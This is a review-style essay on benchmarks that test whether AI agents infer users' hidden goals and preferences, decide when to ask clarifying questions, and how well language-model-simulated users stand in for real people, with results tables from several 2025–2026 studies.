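The language model receives the human's plan, the rules of the puzzle, the robot's incomplete list of goals, the real starting position, and the starting position the human believes is real. It then has to name all the human's goals. This is a form of inverse planning in which the model is told the human's beliefs. Knowing what people usually want doesn't help the model when the goals are random.

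Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models that completed most of the puzzles, found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of puzzle. Gemma-4-26B found between 30% and 49%. Completely correct answers, with every goal included and nothing extra, were much less common. Sikes and Sreedharan then had the models ask questions, which another language model answered on the human's behalf. The table shows how often the models' answers were completely correct with and without those replies, using the same prompt wording.

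| Puzzle | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after questions | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 19% | 27% | 13% | 42% |
| Childsnack | 24% | 13% | 20% | 18% |
| Driverlog | 39% | 31% | 31% | 32% |
| Rovers | 52% | 37% | 22% | 21% |
| Satellite | 12% | 11% | 4% | 8% |

The improvement on block stacking isn't good evidence of inference, because the simulated human often listed the goals outright. More surprisingly, Qwen did worse on the other four puzzles. After it asked questions, 36% of its answers included goals the human didn't have, up from 11%. The simulated human's replies sometimes contained false statements, which may partly explain this.

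The correct answer is known exactly because the program assigned the goals, but the model may not always be able to work them out. If a plan ends with the robot lifting block 2 off block 1, the human may want block 2 in the robot's hand or the top of block 1 clear, since the same action achieves both. A perfect score may therefore be impossible, and the study has no human results for comparison. It also didn't test any leading commercial models, which may be much better at puzzles like these.

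### Needs that emerge over many sessions

Office work has fewer exact answers, but it gives an agent more clues about what the user wants. *π-BENCH* (2026) has five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each gives the agent 20 tasks in separate sessions that share the same files. Specialists based the tasks on their own work routines, and human experts reviewed them. The opening requests leave out 524 needs, such as a naming convention the user chose in an earlier session. GPT-5.4 plays the users, tracks these needs, and grades the parts of the work that simple rules can't check.

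Each need ends up in one of three groups:

- The agent meets it without being told.
- The agent asks about it and the user answers.
- The user has to bring it up herself.

The proactivity score is the share of needs in the first two groups. *π-BENCH* labels needs in the second group "inferred", although the agent learned of them by asking. A high proactivity score could therefore come from good inference, good questions or both. A separate completeness score measures how much of a checklist the finished work satisfies.

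Of nine models, GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score, 67.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completeness score, 67.6%. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% for completeness but only 43.1% for proactivity, so it often did decent work once the user explained what was missing. The gap between the two scores was especially large when agents prepared legal matters for someone else to take over. They satisfied an average of 84.1% of the checklist but dealt with only 38.1% of the unstated needs before the user raised them. They could draft the document but often left the user to point out missing papers or follow-up work.

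To test whether agents use earlier sessions, the researchers ran the last task in each group of related tasks without the sessions before it. Proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points across three models, while completeness fell by only 2.5. GPT-5.4's proactivity dropped from 78.5% to 64.9%. The earlier sessions helped, but GPT-5.4 could still meet most of the needs without them by asking, reading the files or following normal professional practice.

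The part that did depend on history may also have been recall rather than inference. Removing the history lowers the agent's score whether the user said in an earlier session how she wants her files named or the agent worked out the convention from her old files.

### Learning which tool a user prefers

In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) built a test in which knowing what most people want doesn't help. The agent has six tools in each of ten areas, such as travel and finance. A program randomly assigns each simulated user a favourite tool in each area. Nine requests in ten don't mention a tool, so two users can make the same request but need different tools. The remaining requests name a tool other than the user's favourite, and the agent should use the named tool.

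Each user makes 500 requests, and after each one the agent gets feedback on whether it picked the right tool. Gan and colleagues then test it on new requests without feedback. They compare language models with two simple statistical methods. One counts how often each tool has been right for this user. The other, called a bandit, mostly picks what has worked before but also tries tools it has little data on. The table shows the results with GPT-5.2.

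| How the agent chooses | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without any history | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with the five latest successes in that area | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with the bandit's probabilities | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with a full record of successes and attempts | 64.8% |
| Simple counts | 73.6% |
| Bandit | 81.0% |
| Bandit, with GPT-5.2 checking whether the request names a tool | 86.9% |

Without any history, GPT-5.2 did about as well as an agent that follows explicit requests and otherwise picks one of the six tools at random. Such an agent would be right 25% of the time. The statistical methods did much better, although they can't recognise when a user names a different tool. They also relied on GPT-5.2 to first identify which area each request belonged to.

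The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.2 with the full record, because each agent learns from its own choices, and one that chooses badly at first collects a worse record. But this can't easily explain the result when GPT-5.2 had the bandit's probabilities in its prompt. Those probabilities ranked the user's favourite first in 94.1% of cases, yet GPT-5.2 chose correctly only 53.1% of the time. Like the models that predicted rock but didn't play paper, it failed to act on good information about the other party.

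Statistics on past choices lose their advantage when the request itself indicates the right tool. In a further experiment with Qwen3-30B, every ordinary request described what made the right tool suitable without naming it. Qwen was right 93.4% of the time with no history, while the bandit with a language model's help was right 62.5% of the time. Giving Qwen the full record of past choices lowered its score to 74.4%. Lampinen's agents made a similar mistake when they used memories of an earlier request in a task where those memories didn't apply.

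Habits can also change. When the program gave every user new preferences halfway through, the accuracy of simple counts fell from 33.5% to 17.9%. The accuracy of the bandit helped by a language model fell only from 45.6% to 41.6%, because it tried other tools when the old favourites stopped working. Scores were lower in this experiment because the users varied their choices, so even someone who knew their tastes perfectly would often have picked the wrong tool. Real users are harder still, since they rarely say after every task whether the agent chose well.

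### Would a different user need a different answer?

The working definition requires an agent to respond to evidence about the particular user or situation. The five tests differ a lot in how well they can show that an agent does this.

| Test | Evidence about this user | Could a shared norm give the answer? | Matched cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirdeshmukh and Wetter | Sometimes, in her files and settings | Usually | No |
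| Li and colleagues | Only her question | Yes | No |
| Sikes and Sreedharan | Her plan and beliefs | No | No pairs, but the goals vary at random |
| *π-BENCH* | Earlier sessions and files | Sometimes | Partly: removes the history but doesn't reverse it |
| Gan and colleagues | Feedback on earlier choices | No | Nearly: different users make the same requests |

The AirPods scenario shows how a test based on norms can overlook what a particular user needs. The balance on her phone is an accessibility setting, and she may have moved it to the right because she hears poorly in her left ear. To pass, the agent has to centre the balance, and none of the criteria require the agent to restore it. In other scenarios, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter treat it as a failure when an agent changes a setting for a temporary purpose and doesn't restore it.

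Some of their scenarios would make good matched cases with a small change. In one that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter describe on the leaderboard, a user asks the agent to delete old interview recordings to free up space. Four are past the 90-day limit for keeping them, but two of those are attached to unfinished tasks in her reminders. Gemini 3 Flash found the link and kept those two, while GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 deleted all four. A second version could mark the tasks as finished, so that the agent should delete all four. An agent that always kept anything attached to a reminder would then fail. Comparing the two versions would show whether an agent had used the evidence about her work or was just being cautious.

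The tool-choice test comes closest to the working definition, but the simplest method that passes it is a table of counts. The counts depend on the user's own reactions, would be different for another user, and predict her favourites far better than chance. The table doesn't represent her beliefs or the reasons for her choices. Understanding her reasons wouldn't help an agent in this test, because the program picks her favourite in each area independently, so the agent would have to start again with every new area. A real user who always takes the cheapest taxi may well want to see the cheapest flights first, and an agent that understood why could get her first flight booking right.

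## Tests in which the agent must decide whether to ask

A user's past choices don't always show what she wants now. If she tells an agent to book her usual restaurant for tomorrow, her old reservations may show which restaurant she means, but not that three cousins are joining her. The agent can guess the party size, ask her, or accept the number already on the booking form. Guessing and accepting the form's number can produce the same booking, but an agent that guesses has at least detected that the request leaves out the party size.

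### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theory has a rule for this choice: ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of the question. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this value-of-information rule to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language agents as follows:

1. The value of acting now is the expected value of the best action, given what the agent believes.
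2. For each possible answer, the agent works out what it would then believe and how good its best action would be. The value of acting after the answer is the average of these, weighted by how likely each answer is.
3. The value of the question is the value of acting after the answer minus the value of acting now.
4. If the best available question is worth more than it costs, the agent asks it. Otherwise it acts.

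Suppose the right table is worth 10 points to the user and the wrong one 4, and the agent is 70% sure that she wants the quiet room. Booking a table there now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If the agent asks and she answers truthfully, it will book the right table and she will get 10, so the question is worth 1.8 points. If the time and irritation of being asked reduce that gain by 1 point, the agent should still ask. If the agent were 95% sure, the question would be worth only 0.3, and it should book without asking. If the restaurant had one table left, the question would be worth nothing, however unsure the agent was, because no answer could change the booking.

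A question can also have little value even when a mistake would be serious. In the earlier example of the upstairs room, the agent could avoid the 50-point loss without asking, by booking downstairs. Asking about stairs would therefore be worth only 0.9 points, the expected loss from booking downstairs.

Sometimes it is better to act first and let the user object. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include this option when calculating whether the agent should ask. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the user wants the quiet room, and she loses 1 point whenever she has to answer a question or correct a mistake. If the agent books the room and tells her, she loses 0.3 points on average, but if it asks, she loses 1 point every time. Acting first works only if she reads the message and the other table is still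 free.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on cooking tasks in which a simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Using Llama-3.1-70B and the profiles of some other users as examples, the method satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions for this task asked about five times as many and satisfied 44%, and an agent that always asked did about six points worse than the method. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, GPT-5.4 mini without the method rarely asked for clarification when its reasoning effort was set above low. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to a question it might have misunderstood.

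The rule depends on accurate estimates. Dong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash guess animals and diagnose illnesses, with five penalties per question tested. Following the rule beat the best alternative at the three lowest penalties but not at the two highest. At the highest penalty, an agent that never asked scored 0, while the one following the rule scored −0.96. With accurate probabilities, the rule should on average do no worse than never asking, so the model probably overestimated how useful its questions would be.

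### Twenty Questions and personal advice

The benchmark by Tsaknakis and colleagues, which supplied the example of the tourist in Mumbai, tests how well a model asks. Each conversation has three roles:

- **The user**, played by GPT-4o, has hidden information and reveals it only in reply to questions.
- **The assistant**, the model being tested, asks one question per turn. After each reply, it also produces a complete answer to the user's request.
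- **The judge**, also GPT-4o, checks whether that answer satisfies everything the user wants. If so, the conversation ends in success.

The benchmark's first task is Twenty Questions, in which the assistant must identify a hidden object. In the other two tasks, the assistant gives advice or summarises a text for a user with particular preferences. The table gives the range of results across four models and several topics. The averages count a failed conversation as having used all its turns.

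| Task | Turns allowed | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, topic known | 20 | 62–95% | 6.6–13.1 |
| Twenty Questions, topic unknown | 20 | 7–97% | 8.3–19.7 |
| Advice, one preference | 10 | 53–100% | 1.8–6.7 |
| Advice, three preferences | 10 | 17–93% | 2.3–9.1 |
| Summary, three preferences | 10 | 44–93% | 3.0–7.5 |

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The differences between topics are more useful. With three preferences, the models succeeded 87–93% of the time on medical care but only 17–50% of the time on shopping.

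The high medical scores may not reflect good questioning. Mistral 7B succeeded in 93% of those conversations, and its successful ones ended after fewer than two questions on average, too few to ask about three preferences separately. One reply may have revealed several preferences, or sensible general advice may have satisfied some by luck. The judge may also have been too generous. Three Claude models reviewed its work, and by majority vote they found that the judge had followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations.

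### Travellers who hint

In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a user planning a trip reveals her preferences gradually and indirectly. If the agent asks about flights, she might say that her schedule is packed and she wants to spend as little time in transit as possible. The agent must infer that she wants a direct flight. If it makes no progress for several turns, she volunteers a hint about another preference. The test therefore requires the agent both to ask good questions and to infer what she wants from her answers.

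The agent searches for options and picks one for each part of the trip, such as the flight or the hotel. It scores 1 for the best option, 0.8 for another that meets all the user's preferences, and 0 for anything else. GPT-4o had the highest average score of the 11 models, 0.33. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the largest share of preferences, 34%. Its own questions accounted for 26 percentage points of that, and hints the user volunteered accounted for 8. Newer models have since replaced these.

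The final score can be misleading. In a variant of the test, agents could submit several options for each part of the trip, and only the best one counted. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 because it covered more possibilities, even though the share of the user's preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%.

### What only the user knows

The request for the usual restaurant comes from *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by researchers at Ohio State University and Apple. It has 130 underspecified tasks on a simulated iPhone belonging to a fictional user, Jordan Avery. The agent starts with a record of 3,051 things Jordan has done on the phone and can ask a simulated Jordan questions at any time.

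The agent can infer some of the missing details from the record, such as which restaurant is the usual one. Only Jordan can supply the others, such as tomorrow's party size. Where possible, the designers chose values for these that differed from the app's defaults, so that an agent couldn't succeed by leaving the form unchanged.

The table shows how often seven agents got each kind of detail right. "Asked for" is the share of details known only to Jordan that the agent asked about. "Useful requests" is the share of its requests that obtained a new detail of this kind.

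| Agent | Tasks fully correct | Inferable details right | User-only details right | Asked for | Useful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
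| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the required actions, so operating the phone was not the main problem. Every agent did much worse on details that only Jordan knew, and asked for fewer than half of them. Ning and colleagues conclude that agents struggle most to recognise which information has to come from the user.

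They examined failures by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Sometimes the agent noticed a gap and filled it with a guess. Qwen often raised the possibility of asking in its reasoning, then decided against it. In other cases the agent never treated the detail as a decision. One agent booked a round trip on the dates already in the form.

Agents sometimes guessed correctly instead of asking. Kimi K3 asked for 15.9% of the details that only the user knew but got 39.3% right. The two figures are averaged differently, but that can't explain the whole gap. A correct booking is therefore weak evidence that an agent knew when to ask, so it helps that Ning and colleagues score the questions separately.

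They also told agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5 then asked for 85% of the details that only the user could provide, up from 26%, and got 82% of them right, up from 42%. So it could find most of the gaps when told to look, much as the models in *SimpleToM* did better after being reminded what Mary knew. But only 43% of its requests were useful, down from 60%.

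Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the questions bother the user and how much harm the mistakes do, and the benchmark assigns no value to either. A few needless questions are worth putting up with to get the dates of a flight right, but not to choose the colour of a calendar entry. Under the value-of-information rule, an agent might even be right to guess a detail that only Jordan knows, if being wrong hardly matters.

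Giving agents more of Jordan's history improved their inferences up to a point, but made them less likely to ask for what the history didn't contain. Qwen3.8-27B asked for 34% of the user-only details without any history, and 21% with the full record. A long record of someone's habits seems to encourage an agent to infer an answer from it, even when it doesn't contain one.

### When there is no preference to report

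All these tests assume that the user could answer if the agent asked. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that often she can't, because she hasn't formed a preference. Someone buying her first hiking boots can state her size and budget, but not how deep the treads should be if she doesn't know that tread depth affects where she can walk safely.

They borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature:

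- **Search features**, such as price, are ones the user can give a preference for as soon as the agent asks.
- **Experience features** are ones she can judge only after seeing examples.
- **Credence features**, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, need an explanation before she can form a view.

In a study with 25 people shopping for a sweater, every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. However, any written preference counted, so people may have made some up just to answer the question.

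*CoShop*, the benchmark that Saracay and colleagues built on this idea, has 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books. The agent talks with a shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences she has formed by then. A question is enough to bring out her view on a search feature, but for other features the agent has to show her examples or explain them. The table shows how often she ended up with the right item.

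| Agent | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The highest score for any agent was 56%, for clothes alone. Searching wasn't the main difficulty for the stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the shopper's preferences at the start, compared with 27.6% after a conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when shoppers could answer any question and 27.7% when they couldn't. It ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm something they had already said.

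Ground truth is harder to establish here than in the other tests. Each shopper represents a real customer, and the right item is the last one that customer bought or rated at least four stars out of five. That item's features count as her preferences. If she bought a grey viscose sweater, she is presumed to prefer grey and viscose, although she may have bought it because it was on sale. She might have liked another sweater among the 37,570 items in the clothing catalogue more, but recommending it would count as a mistake.

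*CoShop* also fixes the shopper's preference before the conversation in which she supposedly forms it. An explanation of fabrics can lead her only to viscose, because that is what the customer bought, while a real shopper might hear the same explanation and choose lyocell. *CoShop* therefore measures whether the agent brings up a particular item's features in the right way, which is useful but much simpler than helping someone make up her mind. *AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark, allows for some change by giving simulated users wishes that no product can meet. They accept a second choice when the agent can't find the first, but the designers wrote that second choice in advance too.

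The way *CoShop* sorts features is also rough, because it relies on how often a feature appears in a customer's purchases compared with the whole catalogue. It therefore treats waterproofing as a feature that every shopper has to see examples of, when most people could say at once whether they want a waterproof coat.

When a user has no preference beforehand, a tester could ask her a month later whether she is still glad she bought the sweater. Her answer would be better evidence than a match with an old purchase, though the agent may have influenced her later opinion too.

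### Is a good question evidence of theory of mind?

Asking useful questions doesn't require any thought about the person who answers them. A hotel collects a lot of information about its guests with a registration form that has the same questions for everyone.

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, show how well such a form can do. Their agents asked simulated users up to five questions about how they liked things explained, then answered a problem for them. On the scale they used, 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. For mathematics problems, the results were:

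| Method | Score | How often a different reply led to a different next question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to ask informative questions | 29.1 | 29% |
| No questions, average user's preferences | 74.3 | Not applicable |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reinforcement learning | 76.2 | 0% |
| Statistical model that picks the most informative question | 80.1 | 39% |

The trained model asked every user the same five questions. It still scored 76.2, barely more than the method that asked nothing. An evaluator who saw only its score and its polite questions might have concluded that it understood each user.

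A test of questioning should therefore report what a fixed questionnaire would score. None of the four main benchmarks in this section does.

| Study | Closest comparison to a fixed questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Tsaknakis and colleagues | None |
| *UserBench* | None |
| *iPrefBench* | A prompt to ask before starting, but the agent chooses the questions |
| *CoShop* | Random or popular items, with no conversation |
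| Dong and colleagues | A fixed number of questions, which the model chooses |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Agents that always or never ask |
| Bose and colleagues | The trained model, which became a questionnaire on mathematics |

A choice of question that depends on what the agent has already learned is harder to fake. Bose and colleagues give the example of two users with the same problem, one who says she likes a conversational tone and one who says she dislikes it. The trained model next asks both about academic citations. The statistical model asks the first about humour and the second about formal definitions, because people who dislike a conversational tone often want formal definitions. A good question distinguishes between the hypotheses about the user that are still consistent with her replies.

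Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, offer a stricter check. Their agents plan things like delivery routes for an operator who knows facts that are missing from the records. Many facts that affect the best plan are paired with one that sounds just as important but makes no difference. For example, one van may have to return so early that the routes must change, while another has a deadline it would meet anyway. A questionnaire would cover both vans, but an agent that has thought about its plan should ask only about the first.

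Three of the four models asked questions regularly. They learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins that did not, so their questions were only slightly better targeted than indiscriminate ones. On the larger tasks the difference disappeared, even for GPT-6.1 Sol, which asked roughly 11 questions per task. A script that asked about every hidden fact in turn led to the best plan on 21 of the 22 tasks where the researchers tried it. The script had the advantage of a list of what to ask about, but it did no reasoning. The hidden items were mostly facts about vans and shifts rather than preferences, though the same design would work for preferences.

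Even a well-chosen question isn't specific evidence of theory of mind. The statistical model of Bose and colleagues is a form of linear regression with about 12,000 parameters and has no concept of a person. Twenty Questions rewards the same skill when the player has to identify a fruit. Good questions show that an agent keeps track of several hypotheses and knows which answer would decide between them, but not that it treats those hypotheses as being about somebody's mind.

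Matched cases could get closer to that. In one case, the woman who found Tuesday at Carlo's hard work and Thursday perfect sat beside the band on Tuesday and in the back room on Thursday. The noise may have bothered her, or her friends may have argued. Asking whether it was the music would show which explanation is right and which table to book. In the other case, she sat in the back room both times, so the question would be pointless. An agent that asks it only in the first case has considered why she said what she did.

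A tester could also vary what the user knows. Someone whose messages show that she sews her own clothes can probably say whether she wants viscose or lyocell, while most shoppers would need an explanation first. An agent that asks her directly but explains the difference to other shoppers is adapting to what each user knows, which a questionnaire can't do. *CoShop* has users who differ in this way, but none of its five agents volunteered an explanation of a technical feature to any of them.

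## Simulated users as stand-ins for real ones

Language models played the shoppers in *CoShop*, Jordan in *iPrefBench*, and the users in most of the other interactive tests. How much the agent has to infer depends on what the simulated user says and when.

### Why testers simulate users, and how

Researchers use simulated users mainly because real ones are expensive. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) had 107 people hold 909 conversations with language models about maths problems and documents they were writing. The conversations took more than 20 minutes on average and cost about $10,000 in total. People recruited to test another model might also be harder to please, which would make the results hard to compare. The same simulated user can talk to every model, and it costs less than 3% as much.

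The usual method comes from a customer-service benchmark, which has no connection with *π-BENCH* despite the similar name. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task works like this:

1. The simulated user gets an instruction that the agent can't see. One says that she is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money.
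2. She talks to the agent, which has to find out what she wants and follow the company's policies.
3. The agent uses tools to look up and change her orders.
4. A program compares the final database with the one correct result and checks that the agent gave her the information she wanted. The agent scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise.

Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions until each allowed only one correct result. This makes scoring fast and objective, but it also gives the simulated user a settled answer to every question that matters, unlike a traveller who has no view yet on inns and hotels.

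### When the simulated user gives the answer away

Suppose a simulated user's hidden instruction says that she wants a table for six on Friday, dislikes noise and has a friend on crutches. Her calendar and past bookings contain evidence of both needs. She asks for the table, and the agent asks what time she would like. She replies, "Eight, please. Somewhere quiet, as I can't stand noise, and on the ground floor, because my friend is on crutches."

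The agent books a quiet table downstairs and passes the test without inferring anything. A person might just have typed "8", and the agent would then have needed to check the calendar, ask about the guests, or risk booking the wrong table. Both conversations could end with the same booking, so a test that scores only the booking would give them the same score.

A tester can partly fix this by recording who first mentioned each preference, and when. *π-BENCH* and *UserBench* separate what the agent found out from what the user volunteered. But such records don't help if simulated users volunteer so much that the agent has little left to find out.

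### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups each covered the full set, producing 495 conversations. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers with the same agent.

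The researchers combined six scores into an index of how closely each simulator resembled people. The table compares the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, with people. The figures for people measure how closely one group of people matched the others.

| What the score compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style, such as politeness and message length | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How much information users give, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
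| Uncertainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Frustration, accusations and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| How often the agent succeeds | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **Average** | **92.7** | **76.0** |

The score for each behaviour is twice the smaller figure divided by the sum of the two. For example, people were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, so the score is 48 out of 100.

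Style accounts for about 7 points of the 16.7-point gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people on the index, while information accounts for less than 2. One of the style measures is how often a user types a dash, which hardly affects the difficulty of the agent's job. So a simulator could gain several points without becoming a better test of inference.

The differences in information are smaller but matter more for preference inference. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for his name, postcode and order number, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and a refund through PayPal in a single message, and finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

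Simulators also tended to go along with the agent's mistakes. In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong reservation, and the person playing the customer replied "Wrong reservation" twice. When GPT-4o played the same customer and learned that a reservation was for a different trip, it apologised and told the agent to add three bags to it anyway. Zhou and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations. Their broader measure of reactions to errors is weak evidence because it counts words such as "instead" in all of a user's messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

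The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It looked better with most general-purpose models as simulated users than it did with people. Newer models weren't reliably more realistic, since Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It became less polite and put a smaller share of what it said into its first two messages, which brought it closer to people. But it also sounded much more uncertain than people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

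### Ratings and rewards

After each conversation, the customer rated the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale, and gave overall scores that were higher by 18% of the scale. However, it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

People were about as likely to consider the task successful whether the automatic reward gave the conversation a 0 or a 1. They considered it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that scored 1.

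The reward's weak relationship with users' own judgements is a serious problem if a benchmark is supposed to measure whether users get what they want, but it doesn't show that the reward is usually wrong. A customer may leave happy without knowing that the agent charged the wrong card, an error the database would show. Some conversations that scored 1 but disappointed people may have involved requests that company policy required the agent to refuse. τ-bench also has known flaws in its tasks and rewards.

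### Which people the simulator stands for

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated users represent some people better than others. They had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do retail tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent.

The first experiment kept the agent, GPT-4o, the same and changed only the model that played the user. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. On a leaderboard, this gap of about nine points would look like a real difference in ability between two agents.

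To compare simulated users with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They defined difficulty by how many of five attempts the agent had completed with a simulated user. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 50% in those simulated attempts. The averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, the agent had never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Across the six levels, the two rates differed by a weighted average of 15.1 percentage points.

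Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance, since an agent whose true success rate is 20% will fail all five attempts about a third of the time. Chance is a poorer explanation for the moderate tasks. The agent averaged above 60% across all retail tasks, so repeating the moderate tasks would more likely have raised the simulated success rate than lowered it.

The largest differences between groups were within the United States. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white participants who mostly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% of the time with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated user's success rates differed from those of African American Vernacular English speakers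 by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for Standard American English speakers.

The overall difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. The design can't separate dialect from race or from other differences between the groups. Even so, a benchmark with one simulated user would not have revealed the problem, because it gives a single success rate for everyone. Among adults aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, with no significant differences between countries.

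Giving the simulated user an Indian name and a home in Mumbai brought its results 7.9 points closer to those of Indian participants, but giving it a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi moved them 8.6 points further from those of Kenyan participants.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Role-playing may exaggerate this difference, because a participant can overlook a line in her instructions but would be unlikely to forget a lamp she really wanted to return.

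### Simulators trained on what users wrote

Developers train most language models to be helpful assistants, which may be why the models are so patient and articulate when they simulate users. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained models to write the user's side of a conversation. They summarised what each person was trying to do in 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT, then trained a small Llama model to produce that person's next message or end the conversation.

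When this simulator, UserLM-8b, replaced GPT-4o as the user, the success rate of a GPT-4o assistant on coding and maths problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic because UserLM-8b's language was much closer to that of real users. But an assistant could also do worse because the simulator described the task badly.

Something like this seems to have happened in τ-bench, whose instructions are longer and more detailed. UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' similarity index. It put nearly twice as many identifiers, such as email addresses and order numbers, into each message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, so a simulator can make a test too hard as well as too easy.

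*ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a better way to check whether a simulator has learned how people react. Google researchers collected more than 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with either a helpful agent or one designed to misunderstand them, without knowing which they had. The researchers then trained a simulator only on conversations with the helpful agent and had it talk to the bad one. It expressed more frustration and rejected more suggestions, as people had. A simulator that had only been told how to behave stayed polite and patient. Another program could still identify nearly all the simulated conversations as artificial, but reacting to a bad agent as people do probably matters more for a test than passing for human.

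### Information that the agent has to earn

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, published a more direct remedy in September 2026. Their simulated users talk to AI companions about personal problems. Each has a list of things it might reveal, and a disclosure gate controls how much it can say based on how the companion has behaved. There are five gates:

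| Gate | What the companion has to do | What the user may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Nothing | Surface facts |
| Asked or natural | Ask a relevant open question, or let the topic come up naturally | Surface facts |
| Felt heard | Describe the user's feeling accurately, without judging it or overriding it with advice | Feelings |
| Felt safe | Keep this up for at least two exchanges | Feelings |
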